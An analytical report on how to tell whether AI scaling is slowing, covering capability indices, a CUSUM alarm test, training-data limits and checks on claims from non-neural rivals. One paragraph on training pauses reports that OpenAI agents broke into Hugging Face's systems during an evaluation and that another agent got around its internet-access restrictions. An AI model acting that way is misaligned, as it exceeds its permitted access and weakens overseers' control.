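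The evidence on costs gives Ord's argument mixed support. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more on its index than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, but cost about 60 percent more to run, so some of the improvement came from spending. Astra also matched a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40 percent of the cost per task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later version beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI's claim about its own product is right, better methods are making up for at least part of the poor returns Ord describes, which he calculated from an early model.

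Ord's argument has not yet been properly tested. It implies a slowdown once RL takes a large share of the training budget, and he expects appreciable slowing from 2027. Until then, anyone tracking progress should plot both the best score at a fixed cost per task and the best score at any cost. If only the second keeps rising, the gains are coming from developers spending more on each answer.

### Where the measures stood in late 2026

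One well-known measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that it can outlast any single test. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope (unrelated to the exponent above). A statistical fit estimates all three together from the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

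Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, meaning the best model at each date, gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. A later Epoch analysis starts the count at the first reasoning models and finds 14 points a year, against 6 for models that don't reason at length. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, on or slightly above that trend. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

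A steady index doesn't mean that the return on computation is steady. The index could stay on trend while pre-training produced smaller gains, if RL, longer thinking or better research made up the difference, as the gap between 14 and 6 points suggests they have. The trend does rule out a large slowdown in overall capability on these benchmarks up to September 2026. In 2026, Transformer similarly found little hard evidence that scaling itself would stop working soon.

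The other well-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to a fifth.

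Time horizons have since become a poor way to detect a slowdown, because the tasks are too short to measure the latest models reliably. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours by spring. A plateau at that level would reflect the limits of the tasks more than those of the models.

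Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon can serve as a rough check on each other. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days, which is slower than METR's 89 days but still fast. Nobody knows whether the relationship still holds for horizons longer than 16 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that both series mislead. Benchmarks favour neat tasks with answers that can be checked automatically, he says, and data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

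OpenAI's own figures show a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary research, but they don't show progress stopping. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task agents could complete at those modest success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months. Naam's criterion of 80 percent success is much stricter, and progress by that measure could easily be slower. His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's trend line by several years, but a weaker reason to think the trend has already slowed.

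The most recent evidence points towards acceleration. METR spent months inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The range is wide, the study covers one company, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will last.

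If the finding is right, it also makes a slowdown in scaling harder to detect, because AI systems that do research could keep capabilities rising even while each unit of training computation contributed less.

### How long a slowdown takes to detect

A quarter or two of disappointing releases is weak evidence that scaling has slowed. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 in early June 2026. The next big releases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both fell short of it, and the record still stood at the end of August, nearly three months later. Then GPT-6 Astra beat it by more than 4 points. A funder needs a rule that a lasting slowdown would trigger but a gap like this would not.

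Factories have a standard tool for the same problem, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test. An inspector who wants to know whether a machine has drifted adds up the small shortfalls in its output, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. For the ECI, let x be the gain in the record during a quarter. The running total S starts at zero, and each quarter becomes

S_new = max(0, S_old + 3.75 − x − 0.94)

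The expected gain is 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year. Suppose the concern is that this will halve to about 1.9 a quarter. The allowance is half the difference between the two rates, or 0.94, and a quarterly shortfall no larger than that doesn't increase the total. Setting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero keeps a run of good quarters from hiding a later decline.

Here is the test applied to the records from late 2024 onwards, starting from o1-mini's score of 136.6. The last row uses Epoch's rounded score for GPT-6 Astra.

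| Quarter | Record at its end | ECI | Gain | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
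| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 4.5 | 0 |

The total never exceeded 1.1, even after three below-average quarters in 2025. This doesn't independently confirm the trend, because the expected gain was calculated from the same years, so the test becomes informative only with new data.

A lower threshold detects a slowdown sooner but produces more false alarms. If gains really halve, the total rises by an average of 3.75 − 1.9 − 0.94 = 0.91 points a quarter, so it would take a little over four quarters to reach a threshold of 4 and nearly nine to reach 8. The table allows for noise, using a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. It assumes that quarterly gains vary independently around their average and are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

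| Threshold | Average delay after gains halve | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4.7 quarters | 35 quarters (about 9 years) | 11% |
| 8 points | 9 quarters | 280 quarters (about 70 years) | 1.4% |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about eight times rarer but delays detection by another year. The lower threshold seems good enough if an alarm only starts an inquiry. A funder who intends to move staff based on the alarm alone would want the higher threshold, but would then learn of the slowdown more than two years after it began.

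The false-alarm rates depend heavily on the assumed noise. In the seven quarters to June 2026, gains had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that continued, the lower threshold would give a false alarm about once every 240 quarters. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would give one every 11 quarters, too often to be much use. Seven quarters are too few to tell which figure is closer to the true value, and 2 points is a cautious middle value.

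The assumption that quarterly gains are independent is also doubtful. If Epoch overrates one record-holder, that quarter's gain will be too high and the next one too low, and the errors tend to cancel. But a cause that holds back several developers for a year, such as a shortage of memory chips, would produce a run of low quarters and more false alarms than the table shows.

Epoch fits all its scores together, so a model's score can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. In July 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch's scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 as 159 and 161, and a later edition lists them as 161.6 and 162.5. The 2.6-point revision to Opus 5's score is more than half the gain expected in a quarter. In November Epoch also moved the index to a new statistical model. Anyone running the test should therefore recalculate the whole series from a single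 edition each quarter, rather than compare scores from different editions.

### Other causes that look like a slowdown

An alarm indicates that measured gains have fallen but doesn't identify the cause. Several possible causes are unrelated to the limits of deep learning.

The most common cause of an apparent plateau is that scores are already close to the benchmark's maximum. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives about two years for the leading ones. By Epoch's formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, such as ARC-AGI, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises a score of 50 percent by about 5 percentage points, but a score of 95 percent by only 1. A model near the top could therefore improve a great deal while its score hardly changes. Errors in the test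 can make scores level off even lower. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score only around 90 percent.

A benchmark can also saturate too quickly to measure gradual progress. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to hack, and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve. Such a test can show that a model has passed a threshold, but not whether progress beyond it is speeding up or slowing down.

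A benchmark should be dropped from the slowdown test when the best models score above about 90 percent, and its replacement should be added early enough that some models have scores on both. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent before it lists a model. It also helps to track a benchmark that is still far from its ceiling, such as the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges decide whether an AI's work on real freelance projects is as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so not all of the gain came from better models.

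Replacing tests can also create false signals. Artificial Analysis revised its index between July and September 2026, and the top score fell from 61 to 53 even though the models hadn't got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 59 to 47. The software around a model can affect scores just as much. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with an adapter built around OpenAI's own features and 62.7 percent with the neutral adapter. Comparing one model's score using a custom adapter with the next model's score using the neutral one would show a large but meaningless decline.

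Testing errors can also hide a slowdown. Models may have seen the test questions in training, and developers may tune their models to popular benchmarks. If scores on private or newly written tests stop improving while scores on public tests keep rising, the public scores are weaker evidence of progress.

Unreleased models are harder to account for, because the public record covers only the models companies have chosen to sell. Discussing METR's Anthropic study, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A growing delay between training a model and releasing it would make the public trend look slower than the real one. The best check is to ask developers when they finished training each model and how it compares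 with their best internal one. Where they won't answer, system cards and outside evaluations sometimes give dates and partial scores.

A shortage of chips or electricity slows the growth of computation, which can slow the ECI's rise by as much as the CUSUM test is designed to detect. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year while computation grows fourfold, and that all the gain comes from computation. Fourfold growth is 0.6 of a power of ten, so the return is 25 points per tenfold increase. If computation only doubled each year, which is 0.3 of a power of ten, the ECI would rise by 7.5 points a year, or about 1.9 a quarter, which matches that slowdown even though the return on computation is unchanged.

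The supposition is too simple, since better methods and longer thinking also contribute, but the calculation is worth doing before blaming the method. In November 2026 there was little sign of such a squeeze at the two leading developers. Epoch estimated that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Spending is an imperfect measure of training computation, because prices change and a growing share of it may go to serving customers.

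The last confounder, deliberate pauses in training, was new in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had taken a two-week pause in RL training intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and other tool-based uses of its most capable models. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Some research effort also shifted to safety and alignment, where the working time OpenAI records rose by 77 percent between January and September.

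Pauses of a few weeks are too short to set off the alarm. Losing two weeks of a 13-week quarter would reduce growth by about 0.6 points at the expected rate. A longer pause could set it off, because a quarter with no new record adds 2.81 to the running total, S. Two such quarters in a row would cross the threshold of 4, and three would cross 8. OpenAI's autumn pause didn't have this effect, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. To avoid false alarms, a funder can keep a dated list of pauses and leave S unchanged for any quarter that a pause mostly covers. The growth rate should return to normal within a few releases after a pause ends. If it stays low, something besides the pause is slowing growth.

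This correction would fail if developers slowed down deliberately and indefinitely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to pace the frontier, and thezvi's *AI #197* describes a second essay in which Amodei sets out what legislation should include. Under an agreement to slow down, capabilities could rise slowly for years even if deep learning could still improve a great deal. The yearly trend would then be of little use for judging deep learning, and a funder would have to rely on the return on computation. This is one more reason to ask developers to publish their training loss together with the computation used to reach it.

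## Telling whether training data is running out

Scaling would also slow if developers ran out of text to train on. LLMs learn mainly from human writing, which doesn't grow fivefold each year as developers' computation does. A data shortage is more relevant to a change of paradigm than a chip shortage is, because it most affects the methods that need the most data. A rival method that could learn as much from a thousandth of the text would become more competitive.

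*Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a 2026 lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, juxtaposes two statements about whether limited data will stop progress in pre-training. Sutskever said in December 2024 that pre-training as we know it will end because "we have but one internet". A year later Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, described the jump from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 as one of the biggest his team had seen, adding "No walls in sight!" Both could be right, because a finite stock of text limits progress only if developers find no substitute for it.

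### How much text there is, and how fast training uses it

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the standard estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from Epoch AI. They count in tokens, the fragments of text that an LLM reads, each worth about 0.8 English words. They estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, has a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

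Much of that text is low quality. In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Training on the same text several times can multiply the effective stock by up to 5. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It grows by perhaps 0 to 10 percent a year. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold a lot more text, but training on it would be a serious breach of privacy, and competing companies control it. Even if developers could use all of it, it would last only about another year and a half.

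On the demand side, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. For a given C, the best results come from roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and

D = √(20C/6)

The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the formula, a run of that size corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens, and a stock of 300 trillion would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 54 times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation behind frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach the larger size after log 54 / log 5, or about two and a half years, around the start of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also give a median of 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032. They put the final run at 5 × 10^28 operations, which corresponds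 to 400 trillion tokens by their own formula, but the difference changes the date by only about five months.

| Assumption changed | Run that would use the whole stock | Years after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 | 1.1 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 | 4.0 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.0 |
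| Computation grows fourfold a year | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.9 |
| Computation grows sixfold a year | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.2 |
| Only half of each run is pre-training | 5.4 × 10^28 | 2.9 |

The projected date when training data runs out depends most on the size of the stock and the number of tokens per parameter. Developers often "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it more text than the formula recommends, because a small model costs less to run for customers. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. The growth rate of computation matters surprisingly little within the range Epoch AI considers.

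The calculation also assumes that training runs have kept growing since Grok 4, which is uncertain. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but if runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest by then would have been about six times as large. Either a developer has made such a run without disclosing it, or growth paused for a year and the projected date should be about a year later.

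Forecasts of this kind have changed repeatedly. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Nineteen months later the median forecast was 2028, because carefully filtered web text had proved as good for training as books and scientific papers, and repeating text had done little harm. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* included images, video and audio and estimated a stock equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* concluded that public text would last until at least 2027 and that a data bottleneck "seems surmountable". Google DeepMind commissioned that work, although the conclusions are Epoch's. The longer version, *AI in 2030*, adds that human text might run out by 2030 but data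 as a whole probably won't. None of the ten latest items on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which run to November 2026, estimates the stock again, so 300 trillion tokens is still Epoch's latest figure for human text alone, and it is more than two years old.

### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on repeated data to measure how well it replaces new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

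Their formula assumes that each pass over the text is worth slightly less than the one before. If the drop is a fraction δ, then E passes over U unique tokens are worth U·(1 − (1 − δ)^E)/δ fresh ones, a sum that *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes out. Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where D′ is the effective amount of data, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. Each repeat is then worth about 6 percent less than the last. Four passes equal 3.7 passes over new text, sixteen equal 10.5, and forty equal 14.9. No number of passes is worth more than sixteen. (The 300 trillion tokens already include an allowance for repeats, so anyone who multiplies that figure by four is counting them twice.) Mixing in computer code helped as well. It roughly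 doubled the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model can get from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With standard settings, too many passes over the data made the loss rise, because the model began to memorise its training text. The formula above cannot represent this rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues had left out most such runs when they fitted it. But two old techniques helped a great deal. One is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The other technique is to train several models separately and average their predictions.

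Kim and colleagues express the gain as a ratio, D′/D, where D is the data a new method used and D′ is the data the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each gave a ratio of 3.75. Extrapolating to unlimited size and number of models gives 5.17. In a separate experiment, they continued training an existing Llama model on mathematical text. Eight averaged models that had seen 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6 percent across three tests, while a single model that had seen 73 billion tokens with the usual settings scored 39.2 percent. Part of that gain came from using smaller batches.

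These experiments were small. The largest dataset in the tests from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimated stock, and the claim that the ratio holds at larger sizes is based on curves fitted to four points. The method also uses a lot of computation, though in the experiments a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on the output of eight models kept 83 percent of the benefit. Fivefold annual growth in computation raises the demand for text by √5, or about 2.24 times, a year. If the ratio did hold, a factor of 3.75 would therefore cover about 1.6 years of growth in demand, and a factor of 5.17 about two years.

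Developers could also enlarge the model while keeping the dataset fixed. In the fuller scaling law, L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, this shrinks A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged, so progress must eventually level off. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this approach could gain at most the equivalent of using about 100 times more computation with model size and data scaled in the ideal proportions.

None of these figures is a reliable ceiling. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that text will be scarce for the largest training runs of 2028 to 2030, but notes that published estimates of how much text an LLM needs come mostly from research that assumed unlimited text. Companies that have spent several years trying to use less text may well need less than these estimates suggest, and would have little reason to publish their results.

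### Synthetic text and generated tasks

Models can also generate their own training data. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The usual objection is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. When each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, information about the original human text is lost and the output becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which synthetic data gave diminishing or negative returns, and other work in which including human text reduced the damage.

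Kim and colleagues tested one such mix. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a second model of the same size on the generated text together with the original 200 million tokens of human text. The second model was clearly better than the first. One theory is that such training has much the same effect as averaging two models. If so, synthetic text of this kind helps a model extract more from what people have written but adds no new facts about the world. The experiment shows that training on a model's own output needn't cause collapse, but it covers only one generation, so it doesn't show that developers could repeat the process ten times.

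The case is stronger where a computer can check the output, because the check adds information that no human text contained. AlphaGeometry and AlphaZero learned entirely from data of this kind. RL in generated environments applies the idea to LLMs: software produces coding problems, mathematical questions or simulated office work, and a program decides whether the model succeeded. Epoch AI considers the value of synthetic data better established since reasoning models appeared, and cites reports that training after pre-training could soon use as much computation as pre-training itself. (Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the estimate of the text stock, has since left Epoch to co-lead Mechanize, which builds such environments.)

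It is hard to estimate how much human text an RL environment replaces. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so a model learns little from RL per unit of computation. It can still learn things that nobody has written down. But gains on tasks with checkable answers are weak evidence that RL will help in subjects such as history or management, where no program can mark the answer. A shortage of human text would probably do the most damage in those subjects.

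### What would count as a signal

Running out of text would be weak evidence that anything will replace deep learning. When it happens depends on how much people have written and how fast data centres grow, so it would happen at about the same time whether or not a successor existed. It may already have happened. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, or if developers use 200 tokens per parameter, the text ran out in the summer of 2026, while Epoch's capability index stayed on trend. Outsiders would have struggled to notice, because developers of the largest models often don't report the size of their datasets.

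If all the substitutes failed together, that would be much stronger evidence. Once the stock is in full use, developers who want to keep increasing computation fivefold a year, with model size and data in the ideal proportions, will need 2.24 times as much effective data each year as the year before. New human writing supplies a factor of 1.1 at best, so the substitutes would have to roughly double the effective data every year. Each substitute can fail in a measurable way.

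| Substitute | What to measure | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, weight decay, averaging | D′/D on datasets that differ in size by a factor of ten or more | The ratio falls towards 1 as the dataset grows |
| Images, video and audio | Loss on text, with and without the other media | No gain from adding them |
| Synthetic text | Loss on newly written human text, with and without synthetic text in the mix | No gain at any proportion |
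| RL in generated environments | Scores on tasks unlike the training tasks, as RL computation rises tenfold | Scores rise only on tasks like those in training |

Failures in the first three rows would matter little while RL was still raising scores on unfamiliar tasks. All four rows would have to fail, and the slowdown test would have to raise an alarm that chip shortages and pauses couldn't explain. Only developers can measure the last row at full scale. A university group could measure the first row, since Kim and colleagues have published their code and training runs, and a funder could pay to repeat the experiment every year on a larger dataset. Even if all four rows failed, that would be evidence mainly against LLMs rather than deep learning as a whole, since developers short of text might turn to world models trained on video or robot data.

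The other strong signal would be a system with a different design that matches the best models using far less data. Such a system is presumably possible, because people learn language from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM is trained on, although they also learn from their other senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution. The same ratio, D′/D, measures how much less data the new system needs. If the system doesn't predict text, the equivalent is the number of examples an LLM needs to reach a given test score, divided by the number the new system needs.

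The result depends heavily on the comparison. Kim and colleagues' work suggests that a rival needing a fifth as much data as an ordinary LLM might only match a well-tuned group of neural networks. The comparison should therefore be with the best deep learning method for scarce data, and should count everything that went into the new system, including the data used to train any pre-trained network inside it. Hand-written rules also contain knowledge that a count of examples leaves out. By this measure, Mao's hybrid has a ratio of 10, but only on one narrow task.

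The ratio should also not fall as the dataset grows. Suppose each learner's loss follows L = A/D^α + E. If two learners have the same α and E, the ratio between them is the same at every dataset size and depends only on their values of A. Kim and colleagues found α of about 0.23 to 0.24 for all their methods. At that α, cutting the reducible loss by a third is equivalent to using about five times as much data. A learner with a higher α would be far more interesting than one with only a lower A, because its advantage would grow with the dataset. A sensible minimum is a ratio of ten over the best deep learning method, steady or rising across a 100-fold range of dataset sizes. Ten is a judgement, but it is about twice the largest gain that Kim and colleagues extrapolated from tuning and averaging in pre-training, so another round of tuning would probably not erase it.

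A learner could pass this test and still use deep learning. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that when text is scarce, diffusion models, which refine a whole passage step by step, do better than ordinary LLMs, which write word by word. Diffusion models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

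## Checking a claim that a non-neural or hybrid system has matched the best models

A funder would probably first hear of a successor to deep learning through a headline about an unusual system beating the leading LLMs at a task. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, developers and researchers made such claims for energy-based models, active inference, a robot planner and a logic system that needs no training data. A few checks, most of which need few resources, can separate the claims that matter from the rest.

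### What "hybrid" covers

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six classes by how their neural and symbolic parts fit together. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) describes his scheme as one of the most cited, though the field hasn't agreed on a single scheme. In his notation, brackets mark a part that the outer system calls when needed.

| Kautz's class | How the parts fit together | Example |
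|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols such as words go into a network, and symbols come out | An ordinary chatbot |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem-solver calls a network to recognise patterns | AlphaGo |
| Neuro Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | Mao's system for questions about scenes |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | An ordinary network learns from a training scheme based on symbolic rules | A network trained on equations that algebra software has solved |
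| Neuro_Symbolic | Symbolic rules become templates for the network's structure | A network wired to follow a set of logical rules |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner | An LLM that uses a proof checker |

Since an ordinary chatbot is in the top row, calling a system "neurosymbolic" is almost no evidence that deep learning is losing ground. Even Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which argues for the approach, describes it as a "broad church". The classes most relevant to a funder are Symbolic[Neuro] and Neuro Symbolic, because there the symbolic part may do most of the problem-solving. In Neuro[Symbolic], the symbolic part's share depends on how much the network delegates to it. Kautz's own recent work is of this last type. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes it as giving LLMs the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

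### The six checks

They run roughly from the cheapest to the slowest, so a funder can drop most claims early.

1. Find out what the system is made of. List every network in it, including pre-trained ones, note how each part learned, and place the system in one of Kautz's classes.
2. Find out which part does the work. Remove each part, or replace it with something simpler that does the same job, and measure again.
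3. Compare the test conditions. Both sides need the same tools, a similar budget for computation, the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule. If one side trained on the task, the comparison should include a small neural network that did so too, as well as any conventional program that already solves the problem.
4. Find out who ran the test and whether the developers could see the questions beforehand.
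5. Count the unrelated domains in which the system leads, using domains that somebody else chose in advance.
6. Repeat the comparison after each of the next two record-setting frontier models. The record on Epoch's index changed hands in every quarter from late 2024 to September 2026, so this usually takes about six months.

The first check rules out many claims from program synthesis. SOAR, which evolves programs to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 52 percent, but ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the puzzles, describes it as fine-tuning an LLM on its own search traces. The research lab Ndea says its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, so a system that achieved this would still use neural networks.

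Choosing the domains in advance matters because a developer can otherwise search for a favourable one. Suppose a system no better than the best LLM has a one-in-ten chance of appearing to lead in any given domain, through luck or a convenient test. A developer that tries 20 independent domains has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one apparent lead to announce. If an outsider instead picks three independent domains beforehand, the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing to lead in all three.

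### Small agents that beat LLMs on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into small video games without instructions. To score high, the AI must work out the rules and win in about as few actions as a person needs. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest on a preview of the benchmark, with three hidden games to decide the result. The table shows the entries listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The last column gives each agent's total number of actions divided by the number of levels it finished.

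| Agent | Method | Levels finished | Score | Actions per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 12.58% | 14,220 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states, with a small network to rank moves | 13 | 6.71% | 8,393 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search through a graph of screens | 12 | 3.64% | 23,180 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves guided by rules | 11 | 2.24% | 3,626 |
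| Fluxonian | LLM with a small purpose-built language | 5 | 8.04% | 2,378 |
| Play Zero Agent | LLM with video and random moves | 5 | 4.37% | 1,445 |
| Tomas Engine | LLM that often crashed | 1 | 3.70% | 79 |

The four agents without an LLM finished the most levels. But the top two contain neural networks, so the best result without one came from the graph search in third place. An LLM entry came second, however, when ranked by score, which rewards efficiency. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

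StochasticGoose lost its lead on the full benchmark, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 with harder games. It scored 0.25 percent and the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent, according to AIX Global Innovations' *ARC AGI BENCHMARK*. AIX, which is promoting a rival system, calls this a structural failure of deep learning. But some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. The preview apparently used the plain ratio of human to agent actions, and the full version squares it, so an agent that needs eight times as many actions as a person gets 1.6 percent for a level instead of 12.5 percent.

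Frontier models then improved quickly. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the plain software that connects every model to the games in the same way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. A rival system that had scored 30 percent in March would have led by a factor of 60, but an ordinary LLM would have caught up within about four months, which is the kind of case the sixth check is for.

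### How much the surrounding software adds

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent came from a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no extended reasoning, far above its 62.7 percent with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

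Swapping the model and the software separately gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features as the adapter. If the tripling applies to Sol's score of 7.8 percent, Sol would score about 23 percent with both features enabled.

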